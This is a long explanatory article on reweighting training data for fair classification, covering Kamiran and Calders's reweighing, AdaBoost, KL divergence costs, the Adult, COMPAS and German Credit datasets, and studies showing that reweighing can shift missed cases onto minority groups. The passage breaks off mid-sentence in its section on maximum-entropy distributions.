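# Reweighting training data for fair classification with boosting, and what it costs in KL divergence and accuracy

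## Fair training data, boosting and KL divergence

Fair classification is a field of machine learning concerned with automated decisions that treat groups of people unequally. A classifier learns from labelled examples, such as past borrowers marked as "repaid" or "defaulted", then labels new cases. If one group has fewer good outcomes in the examples, the classifier will usually predict fewer for that group too. One remedy keeps every example but changes its weight, which is how much it counts in training, until the groups balance. Boosting combines many crude classifiers into an accurate one and already changes the weights each round, so researchers have tried to build the balancing into it. They commonly use KL divergence, a quantity from information theory, to measure how much the weights have changed.

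### How a classifier inherits a gap

A learning procedure picks the rule with the smallest average error on its examples. If group membership helps to predict the label, a rule that uses it, directly or through a related feature, tends to have a smaller error than one that ignores it.

A toy population of 100 people shows how a classifier can widen a gap between groups. Seventy belong to group A, of whom 35 have the positive label (say, they repaid a loan) and 35 the negative one. Thirty belong to group B, with 6 positives and 24 negatives. Suppose a lender knows only each applicant's group. The best estimate of the chance of repayment is then 0.5 for anyone in A and 0.2 for anyone in B, so a lender who approves everyone above 0.4 approves all of A and none of B. A gap of 30 percentage points in repayment rates becomes a gap of 100 points in approval rates. Real classifiers have more information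 about each applicant, which usually reduces the effect, but Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, a survey of 341 publications, warn that models can amplify the bias in their data as well as replicate it.

Deleting the group column does not reliably help, because other columns can act as proxies for it. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021) give the example of postcode and race in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, and add that removing every correlated feature might make the data much less useful for prediction.

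Group B may really repay less often, or the records may be skewed against it. The arithmetic of reweighting is the same either way, so it can't settle whether to close the gap. That decision requires knowing how the labels were produced. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) describes court data in which the label for reoffending actually records re-arrest, and so depends partly on where the police patrol.

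### Before, during or after training

Hort and colleagues sort the remedies by the stage at which they act. Pre-processing changes the training data or its weights before anyone trains a classifier; a standard example is reweighing, Kamiran and Calders's 2012 rule for weighting examples by group and label. In-processing builds a fairness constraint into the training itself. Post-processing leaves the trained classifier alone and adjusts its outputs, for instance by giving each group its own cut-off score. In-processing is the most crowded field, with 212 of the surveyed publications against 123 for pre-processing and 56 for post-processing. (Seventy publications combine types.)

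Pre-processing works with almost any classifier. Sohn, Lin and Song (2026), in *Task-tailored Pre-processing*, describe a data manager who corrects a dataset once and gives it to users, who then fit whatever models they like without applying any fairness method. When the correction consists of weights, though, the user's learning procedure has to accept them, and some do not. Nearest-neighbour methods, which label a case by a vote among the most similar examples, need substantial modification to use weights.

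Boosting slightly blurs the line between pre-processing and in-processing. In *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) project the boosting weights onto a set of fair weights in every round. They class this as in-processing, although it changes the weighting of the data.

### Measures for data and measures for predictions

The base rate is the share of a group's members who have the positive label: 35/70 = 0.5 in group A and 6/30 = 0.2 in group B. *Data preprocessing to mitigate bias* (Celis, Keswani and Vishnoi, 2020) defines two ratios that equal 1 at parity. The statistical rate is the lowest ratio between two groups' rates of positive outcomes, here 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The representation rate is the lowest ratio between two groups' shares of the data, here 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The 80% rule, a rule of thumb in US labour law, corresponds to a statistical rate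 of 0.8, twice the toy population's.

One ratio can change without the other. For example, adding 40 more people to group B, 8 of them positive, would raise the representation rate to 1 and leave the statistical rate at 0.4.

Base rate, statistical rate and representation rate describe the data and don't require a classifier, while the demographic parity gap and the equal opportunity gap describe a classifier's predictions. The demographic parity gap is the difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions, regardless of the true labels. The equal opportunity gap is the difference between groups in the true positive rate, which is the share of real positives that the classifier predicts as positive.

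For example, a crude classifier predicts repayment for anyone with a savings account. In group A, it gives a positive prediction to 28 of the 35 positives and, wrongly, to 7 of the 35 negatives. In group B, it does so for 2 of the 6 positives and 2 of the 24 negatives. Its accuracy is 80% in both groups, but it predicts a positive for 50% of A and 13% of B. This demographic parity gap of 0.37 is wider than the 0.30 difference in base rates. Its true positive rates are 0.80 in A and 0.33 in B, an equal opportunity gap of 0.47.

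A classifier can also have one gap without the other. One that reproduces every label has an equal opportunity gap of zero but a demographic parity gap of 0.30. Closing the demographic parity gap means predicting positives at the same rate in both groups, and any classifier that does so gets at least 9 of these 100 people wrong, for example by being perfect on A and producing nine false positives in B.

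Celis and colleagues apply the statistical rate to both data and a classifier's outputs, so readers need to check which of the two a reported figure describes. The difference matters because weights influence predictions only by changing which rule the learning procedure picks. The savings-account rule has the same gaps in the population no matter how the training examples are weighted. Asiaee and Aryan's constraint bounds a weighted average over training examples. They call this average a surrogate for fairness and claim no formal guarantee about the classifier's predictions.

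### KL divergence and total variation

Weights that sum to 1 form a probability distribution over the examples, so the question of how much a method has changed the data becomes a question of how far apart two distributions are. For distributions p and q, the KL divergence is

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ p(i) ln( p(i) / q(i) ),

the average, taken under p, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The value is zero if the distributions coincide and positive otherwise.

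In the toy population, the four combinations of group and label have probabilities 0.35 (A positive), 0.35 (A negative), 0.06 (B positive) and 0.24 (B negative). Suppose that someone reweights the people so that each combination has probability 0.25, which brings the statistical rate and the representation rate to 1. The divergence of the new weights from the old is

0.25 × [2 ln(0.25/0.35) + ln(0.25/0.06) + ln(0.25/0.24)] = 0.199 nats.

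Swapping the two distributions gives 0.140 nats. KL divergence is asymmetric because it averages the log ratio of the two distributions using the first one's probabilities as weights. The large change for B's positives, from 0.06 to 0.25, therefore has weight 0.25 when the new distribution comes first and 0.06 when the reference distribution does. Celis and colleagues put the new distribution first, as do Asiaee and Aryan.

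KL divergence is infinite if p gives some probability to an outcome outside the support of q, the set of outcomes with non-zero probability under q, because the ratio p(i)/q(i) then has a zero in its denominator. An outcome with p(i) = 0 adds nothing to the sum, whatever its probability under q. Deleting group B from a dataset therefore gives a divergence of ln(1/0.7) = 0.36 nats if the reduced dataset is p and the original is q, but an infinite divergence if they are swapped. Reweighting always gives a finite divergence when the new distribution is p, because it cannot add a person who is missing from the data. A method that generates new combinations of features can give an infinite one, and Celis and colleagues avoid this by choosing reference distributions that give every possible combination a non-zero probability.

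A chain rule splits the divergence into parts. For group a and label y,

KL(p(a,y)‖q(a,y)) = KL(p(a)‖q(a)) + Σₐ p(a) KL(p(y|a)‖q(y|a)).

It follows from writing each joint probability as p(a)p(y|a), which splits the logarithm of the ratio into a sum of two logarithms, and averaging each of them under p. In the example, moving the group shares from 70:30 to 50:50 adds 0.087 nats. Raising B's base rate from 0.2 to 0.5 gives a divergence of 0.223, which is multiplied by one half because B now makes up half of the data, so it adds 0.112. Group A's base rate doesn't change, so it adds nothing. The parts sum to the total of 0.199.

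If the weights depend only on group and label, reweighting doesn't change the mix of other features within each of the four combinations, so the same rule's term for those features is zero. One can then compute the divergence from the four totals alone, even for a dataset with a hundred columns.

Total variation distance is easier to interpret. It is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event, and it equals half the sum of the absolute differences: here ½(0.10 + 0.10 + 0.19 + 0.01) = 0.20. A classifier's mistakes are an event too, so no classifier's error rate can differ by more than 0.20 between the old weights and the new. Total variation is symmetric and never exceeds 1. Pinsker's inequality ties it to KL divergence:

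TV(p,q) ≤ √( KL(p‖q) / 2 ).

For the toy example the right-hand side is √(0.199/2) = 0.315, which is indeed above 0.20.

The inequality only gives an upper bound on total variation. Balancing the group shares without changing the base rates produces the same total variation distance as the full balance, 0.20, but a KL divergence of 0.087 instead of 0.199. Both shift a fifth of the total weight from group A to group B. The full balance has the higher KL divergence because it puts nearly all of that weight on six people, and KL divergence depends on the ratios between the new and old weights.

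### AdaBoost, one round at a time

Boosting combines many weak learners, simple models that need only do somewhat better than chance, into a single accurate classifier. Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire's AdaBoost was the first practical boosting algorithm. *Explaining AdaBoost*, a chapter that compares analyses of the algorithm, describes it as one of the most widely used and studied. A common weak learner is the decision stump, a tree with one split, such as the savings-account rule.

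Let the labels be +1 and −1. AdaBoost starts with equal weights on all examples and then repeats four steps, which lecture notes from Columbia University set out in an equivalent form:

1. Train a weak learner h on the weighted examples.
2. Add up the weights of the examples that h gets wrong. The total is the weighted error ε, and the edge is γ = ½ − ε.
3. Give h the coefficient α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε), so that more accurate learners count for more.
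4. Multiply the weight of each correctly labelled example by e^(−α) and the weight of each wrongly labelled one by e^α, then rescale so that the weights sum to 1.

The final classifier multiplies each weak learner's prediction by that learner's coefficient, adds up the results to get f(x), and returns the sign of f(x). At any stage, the weight of an example x with label y is proportional to exp(−y f(x)), where f is the sum so far. These exponential weights are largest on the examples that the ensemble gets most badly wrong.

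In the toy population, the first round of boosting starts with a weight of 0.01 per person and uses the savings-account rule as the weak learner. The rule is wrong about 14 people in A and 6 in B, so ε = 0.20, γ = 0.30 and α = ½ ln 4 = 0.693. Since e^0.693 = 2, the weights of the 20 people with wrong predictions double to 0.02 and the other 80 weights halve to 0.005. The weights now sum to 0.8, and dividing by that total gives final weights of 0.025 and 0.00625. The 20 mistakes now make up half of the total weight, so the savings-account rule has an error of 0.5 and no edge, and the next learner has to use a different rule.

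The round has also shifted the balance between the groups, even without a fairness condition. The rule misclassified four of B's six positives, so the total weight on B's positives rises from 0.06 to 0.1125, while the weight on B's negatives falls from 0.24 to 0.1875. The totals for A don't change. B's weighted base rate becomes 0.375, and the statistical rate rises from 0.4 to 0.75. This increase depends on where the rule made its mistakes. If they had been concentrated among B's negatives, the statistical rate would have fallen.

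AdaBoost's guarantee rests on the exponential loss, the sum of exp(−y f(x)) over the training examples. A wrong prediction means that y f(x) is zero or negative, which makes that example's term at least 1, so the average exponential loss is never below the training error. Each round multiplies the loss by (1 − ε)e^(−α) + εe^α. The coefficient in step 3 is the value of α that makes this factor smallest, namely 2√(ε(1 − ε)), which equals √(1 − 4γ²) and is at most exp(−2γ²). Multiplying the factors over all rounds t gives

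training error ≤ exp(−2 × Σₜ γₜ²).

In the worked round, the exact factor is 0.8 and the bound is exp(−0.18) = 0.835, far above the actual training error of 0.20. The bound is loose early on, but it shrinks geometrically. With an edge of only 0.1 in every round, it drops below 0.01 after 231 rounds, which for 100 people means no training errors.

A classifier with zero training error reproduces the labels, so its demographic parity gap on the training data equals the full difference in base rates between groups. Its equal opportunity gap on that data is zero, but the bound does not limit either gap on new cases.

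### Adult, COMPAS and German Credit

Most experiments on fair classification use the same few datasets. Fabris and colleagues surveyed fairness research from 2014 to mid-2021 and counted 118 uses of the Adult dataset, 81 of COMPAS and 35 of German Credit, each more than any other dataset.

| Data | Positive label | Groups | Base rates | Statistical rate | Representation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
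| Toy population | Loan repaid | 70 in A, 30 in B | 0.50, 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Adult | Income above 50,000 dollars | 32,650 men, 16,192 women | 0.30, 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| COMPAS | Re-arrest within two years | 3,696 Black, 2,454 white defendants | 0.51, 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| German Credit | Good credit | 690 men, 310 women (sex unreliable) | 0.72, 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

Adult holds records of 48,842 people from a 1994 US census survey. Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, report its statistical rate as 0.36 and the difference in base rates as 0.195, which together imply the rates for men and women in the table. The dataset's weak point is its income threshold of 50,000 dollars. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, found that this was the 76th percentile of income overall and the 89th among women, so predicting that a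 woman earns no more than the threshold is nearly always correct. This helps a standard logistic regression reach 92.7% accuracy for women, compared with 85% overall. When Ding and colleagues rebuilt the data and moved the threshold to around 25,000 dollars, reaching demographic parity reduced accuracy significantly more. The loss of accuracy from making predictions fair on Adult therefore depends partly on an arbitrary threshold.

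The news organisation ProPublica compiled COMPAS, a dataset of defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom officials assessed with a commercial risk tool in 2013 and 2014. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) showed that ProPublica had applied a two-year cut-off only to people without a re-arrest, and so had wrongly kept 998 people with one. Removing them lowers the overall re-arrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%, and the rates in the table to 0.43 for Black and 0.30 for white defendants. Le Quy and colleagues code re-arrest as the positive class, so a "positive outcome" is a bad one, but the base rate of 0.53 that Oldfield and colleagues report fits only the opposite coding. Depending on the coding and on whether one makes Barenstein's correction, the statistical rate by race ranges from 0.70 to 0.81, which can put it below or above the 80% threshold.

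German Credit describes 1,000 people who took out loans between 1973 and 1975, 700 of them good credit risks. Many papers use it to compare men with women, but Fabris and colleagues explain that one code covers both single men and women who were married, divorced or separated, so nobody can recover a borrower's sex. Age is safer to use for comparisons. Le Quy and colleagues find that 58% of borrowers aged 25 or under were good credit risks, compared with 73% of older ones. The dataset is also small. A typical test set of 200 people contains about 40 people counted as women who have the positive label, and changing one prediction among them moves their true positive rate by 2.5 percentage points.

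Noise of this sort may account for much of the unfairness reported in the literature. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that individual classifiers trained on COMPAS have very different error rates by group, but that an ensemble of many of them has false positive rates only 1.8 to 3 percentage points apart, well below many published gaps. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) argues for replacing single-number gaps with hypothesis tests that adapt to group size.

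The choice of dataset matters as much as the random seed. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) assembled 44 datasets and ran seven fairness methods on 136 combinations of dataset and protected attribute. The ranking of the methods varied considerably across combinations, and none was consistently best, so a narrow win on Adult, COMPAS or German Credit is weak evidence that a method will win elsewhere.

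## Weighting examples by group and label

Reweighing balances a dataset without changing anyone's record. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, a paper that appeared in print in 2012, give each example a weight that depends only on its group a and its label y:

w(a,y) = P(a) P(y) / P(a,y).

P(a,y) is the share of the data with group a and label y. P(a)P(y) is the share that combination would have if group and label were independent, meaning that knowing someone's group wouldn't help predict their label. A combination that is rarer than it would be under independence gets a weight above 1, and a more common one gets a weight below 1.

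In the toy population, 41 of the 100 people have the positive label. If group and label were independent, A's positives would make up 0.7 × 0.41 = 0.287 of the data instead of 0.35, so each of them gets a weight of 0.287/0.35 = 0.82. The other weights are calculated the same way.

| Combination | People | Share before | Weight | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A positive | 35 | 0.350 | 0.82 | 0.287 |
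| A negative | 35 | 0.350 | 1.18 | 0.413 |
| B positive | 6 | 0.060 | 2.05 | 0.123 |
| B negative | 24 | 0.240 | 0.74 | 0.177 |

The weights of A's positives add up to 35 × 0.82 = 28.7 out of the group's total of 70, and the weights of B's positives add up to 6 × 2.05 = 12.3 out of 30. Both base rates are now 0.41, and the statistical rate rises from 0.4 to 1. The overall base rate and the group shares don't change, so the representation rate is still 0.43.

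Every share in the table changes by the same amount, 0.063, which is the product of the two group shares and the gap in base rates (0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3). The total variation distance is therefore 0.126. Kamiran and Calders also describe a more intrusive method, massaging, which relabels some of B's negatives as positives and an equal number of A's positives as negatives. Here it would need 6.3 changes in each group, which they would round up to 7. Reweighing achieves the balance exactly without changing any labels.

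A weight can depend on very few people, though. In Kamiran and Calders's example, employers accept four of five men and two of five women. The accepted women get a weight of 1.5, the rejected women 0.67 and the accepted men 0.75. The only rejected man gets a weight of 2, so anything peculiar about him counts double in training. For learning procedures that cannot use weights, Kamiran and Calders draw a new training set in which each combination of group and label has its balanced size, by duplicating some examples and dropping others.

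### The cost in KL divergence

Many distributions make group and label independent. Reweighing picks the one closest to the original data, if one measures closeness by KL(original‖new). To see why, let p be the original distribution and let q be any distribution in which group and label are independent, so that q(a,y) = r(a)s(y) for some group shares r and some common label shares s. Multiplying and dividing the ratio p/q by p(a)p(y) and then splitting the logarithm gives

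KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a,y) ln[ p(a,y) / (p(a)p(y)) ] + KL(p(a)‖r(a)) + KL(p(y)‖s(y)).

The first term doesn't depend on q. The other two are never negative, and both are zero only if r and s equal the original group shares and label shares. The minimum is therefore at q(a,y) = p(a)p(y), which is what reweighing produces. Including the other features doesn't change this result, because by the chain rule they add another nonnegative term, which is zero for reweighing.

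Only the first term, the mutual information of group and label, remains at the minimum. It measures how far the two variables are from being independent, and it is zero only if they are independent. The KL divergence due to reweighing, in nats, is therefore the amount of information that group and label originally carried about each other.

Each ratio p(a,y)/(p(a)p(y)) is one divided by the weight, which makes the sum easy to work out. For the toy population it is

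0.35 ln(1/0.82) + 0.35 ln(1/1.18) + 0.06 ln(1/2.05) + 0.24 ln(1/0.7375)
= 0.0695 − 0.0579 − 0.0431 + 0.0731 ≈ 0.042 nats.

The sizes of all four combinations of sex and label in Adult follow from the numbers of men and women, the gap between their base rates (19.45 percentage points in Kamiran and Calders's count) and the total number of positive labels (11,687, as Oldfield and colleagues report).

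| Combination in Adult | People | Share | Weight | Share × ln(1/weight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, high income | 9,918 | 0.203 | 0.79 | 0.0485 |
| Men, low income | 22,732 | 0.465 | 1.09 | −0.0412 |
| Women, high income | 1,769 | 0.036 | 2.19 | −0.0284 |
| Women, low income | 14,423 | 0.295 | 0.85 | 0.0466 |

The last column adds up to about 0.025 nats. A rough formula shows what drives the cost:

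cost ≈ ½ × P(A) P(B) × gap² / [P(Y=1) P(Y=0)].

The approximation gives 0.039 nats for the toy population and 0.023 for Adult, a little below the exact values. The KL divergence grows with the square of the gap in base rates, so a dataset with half the gap has about a quarter of the divergence. It is a per-person figure and doesn't measure how sure one can be that the gap is real. Multiplying it by twice the number of people gives the statistic of the G test, a standard test of independence that Kamiran and Calders mention as another possible measure of discrimination. This statistic is 8.3 for the 100 people in the toy population and about 2,480 for Adult, although Adult has the lower divergence per person.

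Which independent distribution is nearest to the original depends on the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence. With the new distribution first, reweighing the toy population gives a divergence of 0.046 nats and is no longer the nearest option. The nearest independent distribution has a divergence of 0.045 nats, with a slightly smaller group B (28% of the data) and a common base rate of 0.404. This difference disappears if the group shares and the overall base rate must stay the same, because only one table of four shares then satisfies independence. Giving all four combinations equal weight also changes the group shares and the overall base rate, and it produces a much larger divergence of 0.199 nats.

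### Balanced data and unequal predictions

Kamiran and Calders argue that a classifier trained on data free of discrimination is "likely" to discriminate less, and they test this by experiment. They do not claim that reweighing guarantees fair predictions. Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) say outright in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* that it offers no guarantee when a classifier is trained for accuracy on the reweighed data, because the rule ignores the distribution of the features.

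The savings accounts in the toy population show how this can happen. After reweighing, group A's account holders have a total weight of 28 × 0.82 = 22.96 for positive examples and 7 × 1.18 = 8.26 for negative ones, so an account holder's weighted chance of repaying is 0.735. In group B the totals are 2 × 2.05 = 4.10 and 2 × 0.7375 = 1.475, which also give 0.735. For people without an account, the weighted chance is 0.15 in group A and 0.34 in group B.

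The classifier with the smallest weighted error therefore predicts repayment for account holders in both groups and nobody else. This is the earlier savings-account rule, so both of its gaps are unchanged. Reweighing equalizes the base rates and makes an account equally good evidence of repayment in either group. But half of A has an account and only 13% of B does, and weights on group and label cannot fully remove that kind of difference.

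Real data have many such features. Kamiran and Calders trained a decision tree on Adult with and without the column for sex, and the demographic parity gap was 16.5 percentage points with it and 16.7 without it. On Dutch census data, removing the column roughly halved the gap, from 34.9 to 17.9 points. Reweighing does not remove the columns that act as proxies for sex.

Balancing one attribute can also increase bias on another. In *Fairness in the prediction of acute postoperative pain using machine learning models*, weighting hospital patients by the deprivation of their neighbourhood made the models' bias by race worse. Weighting by language created a bias where there had been none, raising the ratio of the true positive rate for patients who don't speak English to that for the reference group from 0.91 to 1.35. The formula for the weights has no term for attributes that the user leaves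 out, so it doesn't limit changes in bias on those attributes.

### Which group bears the errors

When reweighing narrows a gap, it can do so by helping one group or by making predictions worse for the other. Kamiran and Calders worked out the split for an idealised case, in which a classifier that reproduces every label has to close its demographic parity gap without changing its number of positive predictions. The smallest possible loss of accuracy is then 2 × P(A) P(B) × gap, which is 12.6 percentage points for the toy population. Half of the errors are false negatives in A and half are false positives in B. If the number of positive predictions can change, the smallest possible loss is 9 points.

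Real classifiers make mistakes even before reweighing, which usually closes only part of the gap. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) measured its effects under these conditions in *Reweighting is not Harmless*. They simulated data for a disease-like outcome, so a false negative is a missed case. Group B always had a base rate of 10%. Group A made up either 20% or 50% of the data and had a base rate of 7%, 10% or 13.5%, which gives six conditions. The chance of the outcome depended on group and on three other features, which the team drew independently of group.

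They repeated the simulation 3,000 times. Each time, they drew 10,000 people per condition and trained six kinds of classifier on 70% of them, with and without Kamiran and Calders's weights. They tested the classifiers on the remaining 30%. The classifiers were two versions of logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest, gradient boosting and a small neural network. Each predicted a positive when the estimated probability was above 0.5.

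When the base rates were equal, reweighing had almost no effect. The results were most troubling when the minority group had the higher base rate. With logistic regression, the minority's false negative rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. The difference in false negative rates between the groups, which is the same size as the equal opportunity gap, shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 percentage points. However, 74% of this large apparent gain in fairness came from missing more cases in the minority, and only the other 26% came from missing fewer in the majority. The demographic parity gap shrank by only about half, from 4.1 to 2.1 points.

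The other five classifiers followed the same pattern, with the minority's false negative rate rising by 3.9 points (gradient boosting) to 6.2 points (the second logistic regression). The decision tree did worst on fairness. Its false negative rates differed between the groups by only 0.3 points before reweighing, and by 4.3 points in the opposite direction afterward. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points for every classifier in every condition, so anyone who checked only accuracy and the gap between the groups would have concluded that reweighing made the classifiers fairer with no downside.

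Reweighing does less harm when the minority has the lower base rate. In that condition, the minority's false negative rate fell by 11.2 points and the majority's rose by 2.0, so only 15% of the narrowing of the gap between them came from extra missed cases in the majority.

### The shift in log-odds

These results follow from the formula for the weights. The odds of a positive label are p/(1−p), and their logarithm is the log-odds, or logit. Among people in group a who share the same features, reweighing multiplies the weight of the positives by w(a,1) and that of the negatives by w(a,0). The odds therefore change by a factor of w(a,1)/w(a,0), whatever the features are. Substituting the formula for the weights turns this factor into the overall odds divided by the group's own odds, so the log-odds of everyone in the group shift by

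logit P(Y=1) − logit P(Y=1|a).

In the toy population, the overall base rate of 0.41 has a logit of −0.36. Group A's base rate of 0.5 has a logit of 0, so A's log-odds shift by −0.36. Group B's base rate of 0.2 has a logit of −1.39, so B's shift by +1.02. Ionescu and colleagues note that only a logistic regression matches this formula exactly, and only if it includes group membership, has the right form, puts no penalty on its coefficients, and is trained on plenty of data. Other classifiers match it approximately.

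The shift has the same effect as giving each group its own cut-off. A prediction of 0.5 after reweighing corresponds to an original probability of 0.59 in group A and 0.26 in group B. People in A whose chance of repaying is between 0.50 and 0.59 lose their positive prediction, and people in B whose chance is between 0.26 and 0.50 gain one. In the savings-account example nobody falls strictly inside either range, so reweighing left the best classifier unchanged. The number of positive predictions a group gains or loses therefore depends on the size of the shift and on how many of its members are near the cut-off.

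The formula also explains why small groups move further. The larger group dominates the overall base rate, so the overall rate is closer to that group's base rate than to the smaller group's. The simulation's four conditions with unequal base rates show this for the group that loses, again with logistic regression.

| Group with the higher base rate | Its base rate, and the other group's | Shift in log-odds | Rise in false negative rate (points) | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members |
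|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority (20%) | 13.5%, 10% | −0.26 | 6.1 | 82 |
| Half of the data | 13.5%, 10% | −0.16 | 3.6 | 48 |
| Half of the data | 10%, 7% | −0.18 | 5.3 | 53 |
| Majority (80%) | 10%, 7% | −0.07 | 2.0 | 20 |

The two middle rows have similar shifts but quite different rises. Ionescu and colleagues attribute the difference to the group with a base rate of 10% having more true cases near the cut-off.

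Accuracy barely changes because the people who lose a positive prediction had scores just above the cut-off. For the minority in the first row, a shift of −0.26 raises the effective cut-off from 0.50 to 0.57. The share of the group with a positive prediction fell from 12.6% to 11.1%, or by 154 per 10,000 members. Of those 154 predictions, 82 were correct and 72 were false alarms, so removing them added 82 errors and eliminated 72. The group's accuracy therefore dropped by only 0.1 points, and the effect on overall accuracy was smaller still because the group was a fifth of the data. Accuracy counts a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, but a hospital that screens for a serious illness would usually consider the missed case much worse.

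This makes the redistribution of errors predictable when the classifier can use group membership, since anyone can compute the shift from the base rates and group sizes before training. The sizes of the harms are less likely to hold in other settings, because Ionescu and colleagues simulated only one binary outcome, two groups and a narrow range of base rates, with a single cut-off of 0.5. They did not model missing data or wrong labels, compare reweighing with other fairness methods, or run it on real datasets. They suggest that people who want equal error rates could set group-specific cut-offs to achieve them directly, but leave testing this to future work.

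### When the labels undercount a group

The simulated labels were correct, so every extra false negative was a real missed case. If many of a group's true cases are unrecorded, the same shift may correct an error. Ionescu and colleagues make this point with the example of postpartum depression. Women from racial and ethnic minorities in the United States are less likely to be screened or treated for it, so their recorded base rate can be low even if their true rate is high. Reweighing would then raise their predicted risk, and some of the resulting "false positives" would be women with unrecorded depression.

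Two hospital studies of this illness show how much the choice of label matters. Wong, Saini and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders*, used screening questionnaire results as the label for 19,430 patients at a Los Angeles hospital that screens everyone after a birth. Minority patients had the higher base rate by this measure, with odds of a positive screen about 1.4 to 1.5 times those of non-Hispanic white patients. Without weights, the models' false negative rate was 18.4 points lower for minority patients. With reweighing, it was 1.8 points higher, and the demographic parity gap fell from 23.8 to 2.2 points. Even though these gaps shrank, Wong and colleagues warn that the weights can "rebias" a model against minority patients, who had more need of detection.

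Liu, Joly and colleagues (2024), in *Preparing for the bedside*, used diagnoses and clinicians' notes instead. In their 2019 hospital data, the recorded rate for non-white patients was 0.48 times the rate for white patients, so reweighing pushes predictions in the opposite direction from the Los Angeles study. They suspected that the recorded rates reflected who received treatment, so they also tried weights based on a published rate of one in seven. At their chosen cut-off, the reweighed models from both versions found only 66% to 72% of recorded cases, compared with 94% for a model retrained without race, which they preferred. Weights that preserve the overall base rate shouldn't cause such a large drop by themselves, so something else in the retraining probably contributed.

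Undercounted labels are a good reason to reweigh, but showing that a group's cases are undercounted takes evidence from outside the dataset, because the weights are the same whether or not the recorded gap is real. Even with that evidence, reweighing moves the group's rate towards the overall recorded rate, which is roughly the right correction only if the groups' true base rates are equal.

### When the classifier cannot use the group

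The simulation also can't show what reweighing does to a classifier that doesn't use group membership as a feature. The other features were independent of group, so without the group column, any classifier would make positive predictions at the same rate in both groups, with or without weights. This limit matters in practice. Kamiran and Calders wanted to use the sensitive attribute only during training, partly because a firm may be legally liable for decisions that depend on it.

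Yang, Chang and Chen (2026), in *Fairness May Backfire*, proved that the two cases differ. They compared the most accurate classifier overall with the most accurate one that satisfies a fairness constraint, such as a limit on the demographic parity gap or the equal opportunity gap. If the classifier may use group membership, the constraint raises the cut-off for the advantaged group and lowers it for the disadvantaged one. The rate that the constraint targets, such as the true positive rate, then never rises for the advantaged group and never falls for the disadvantaged one. As a side effect, precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, never falls for the advantaged group and never rises for the disadvantaged one.

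If the classifier can't use group membership, it has to treat everyone with the same features alike. The constraint then raises the cut-off for people whose features are typical of the advantaged group, including some who belong to the disadvantaged group. Yang and colleagues call these members of the disadvantaged group "masked" candidates. Either group can gain or lose, depending on how the features are distributed, and both can lose together. For example, if predictions change only from positive to negative, and only for people with features typical of the advantaged group, the positive rate can fall in both groups. The gap then narrows only because the rate falls further in the advantaged group.

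Their theorem is about optimal constrained classifiers, not reweighing, but the same mechanism appears in the toy population. Suppose the lender may use savings accounts but not groups. Of the 39 people with an account, 35 belong to A, so A's weights dominate. After reweighing, account holders' chance of repayment falls from 0.77 to 0.74, a log-odds shift of −0.18. The four account holders in B get this reduction too, although a classifier that could see their group would have raised their log-odds by 1.02. People without an account get a shift of +0.25, and more than half of them are in A.

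## Learning a whole fair distribution by maximum entropy

Weights change how much each record counts, but they cannot add a combination of features that nobody in the data has. In a dataset with many columns, almost every combination is missing. One version of COMPAS that Celis and colleagues use has 19 attributes and about 140 billion possible records, but only a few thousand defendants. They argue that a classifier trained on reweighted data may therefore generalise badly, so they assign a probability to every record in the domain, the set of all possible records. A data manager can then draw any number of synthetic records from this distribution and release them instead of the originals.

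Synthetic records can also be added to a real dataset. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) analyses a procedure that adds them until every combination of group and label has as many records as the largest one. In the toy population, this adds 29 positives and 11 negatives to group B.

### Calmon's random rewriting of records

Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, look for a randomized rule that changes each record's features and label but keeps its group. They choose the rule that keeps the overall distribution of features and labels closest to the original, while limiting the difference between the groups' base rates and how much a record may change on average. The problem is convex, so a standard solver can find the best rule.

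The limit on individual changes is essential because, without it, the rule could replace everyone's features and label with those of a random member of the population. The KL divergence would be zero and the base rates would be equal, but each person's new record would be unrelated to their original one.

On COMPAS, the best rule had a KL divergence of 0.021. It lowered the share of Black men labelled as reoffending from 59% to 40% and the share of white men from 43% to 40%. The shares for women did not change. Stricter limits can rule out every solution. When Calmon and colleagues halved the permitted individual change, they found no rule that brought the base rates within about 20% of each other.

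According to the conference version, *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* (2017), the rule must also change the features of new cases before the classifier uses them. A loan decision would then depend partly on a random change to the applicant's record.

Celis and colleagues' main objection is to the size of the problem. It has more than one variable for every point in the domain, so each extra yes-or-no attribute at least doubles the number of variables. The small version of COMPAS has 144 possible records, each of which can turn into any of 36 combinations of features and label, so the solver has to find 5,184 probabilities. The larger version would need 140 billion variables even with only one per point. A reviewer for NIPS 2017, which published the method, said that the number of examples needed to learn the rule reliably also grows exponentially with the number of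 attributes.

### Why the nearest distribution has exponential weights

Celis and colleagues avoid this explosion by using a property of KL divergence. Let q be a reference distribution over points i. Suppose that a new distribution p has to give some quantities gₖ(i) the averages bₖ. For example, if g(i) is 1 for members of group B and 0 for everyone else, its average is B's share of the data. The task is to

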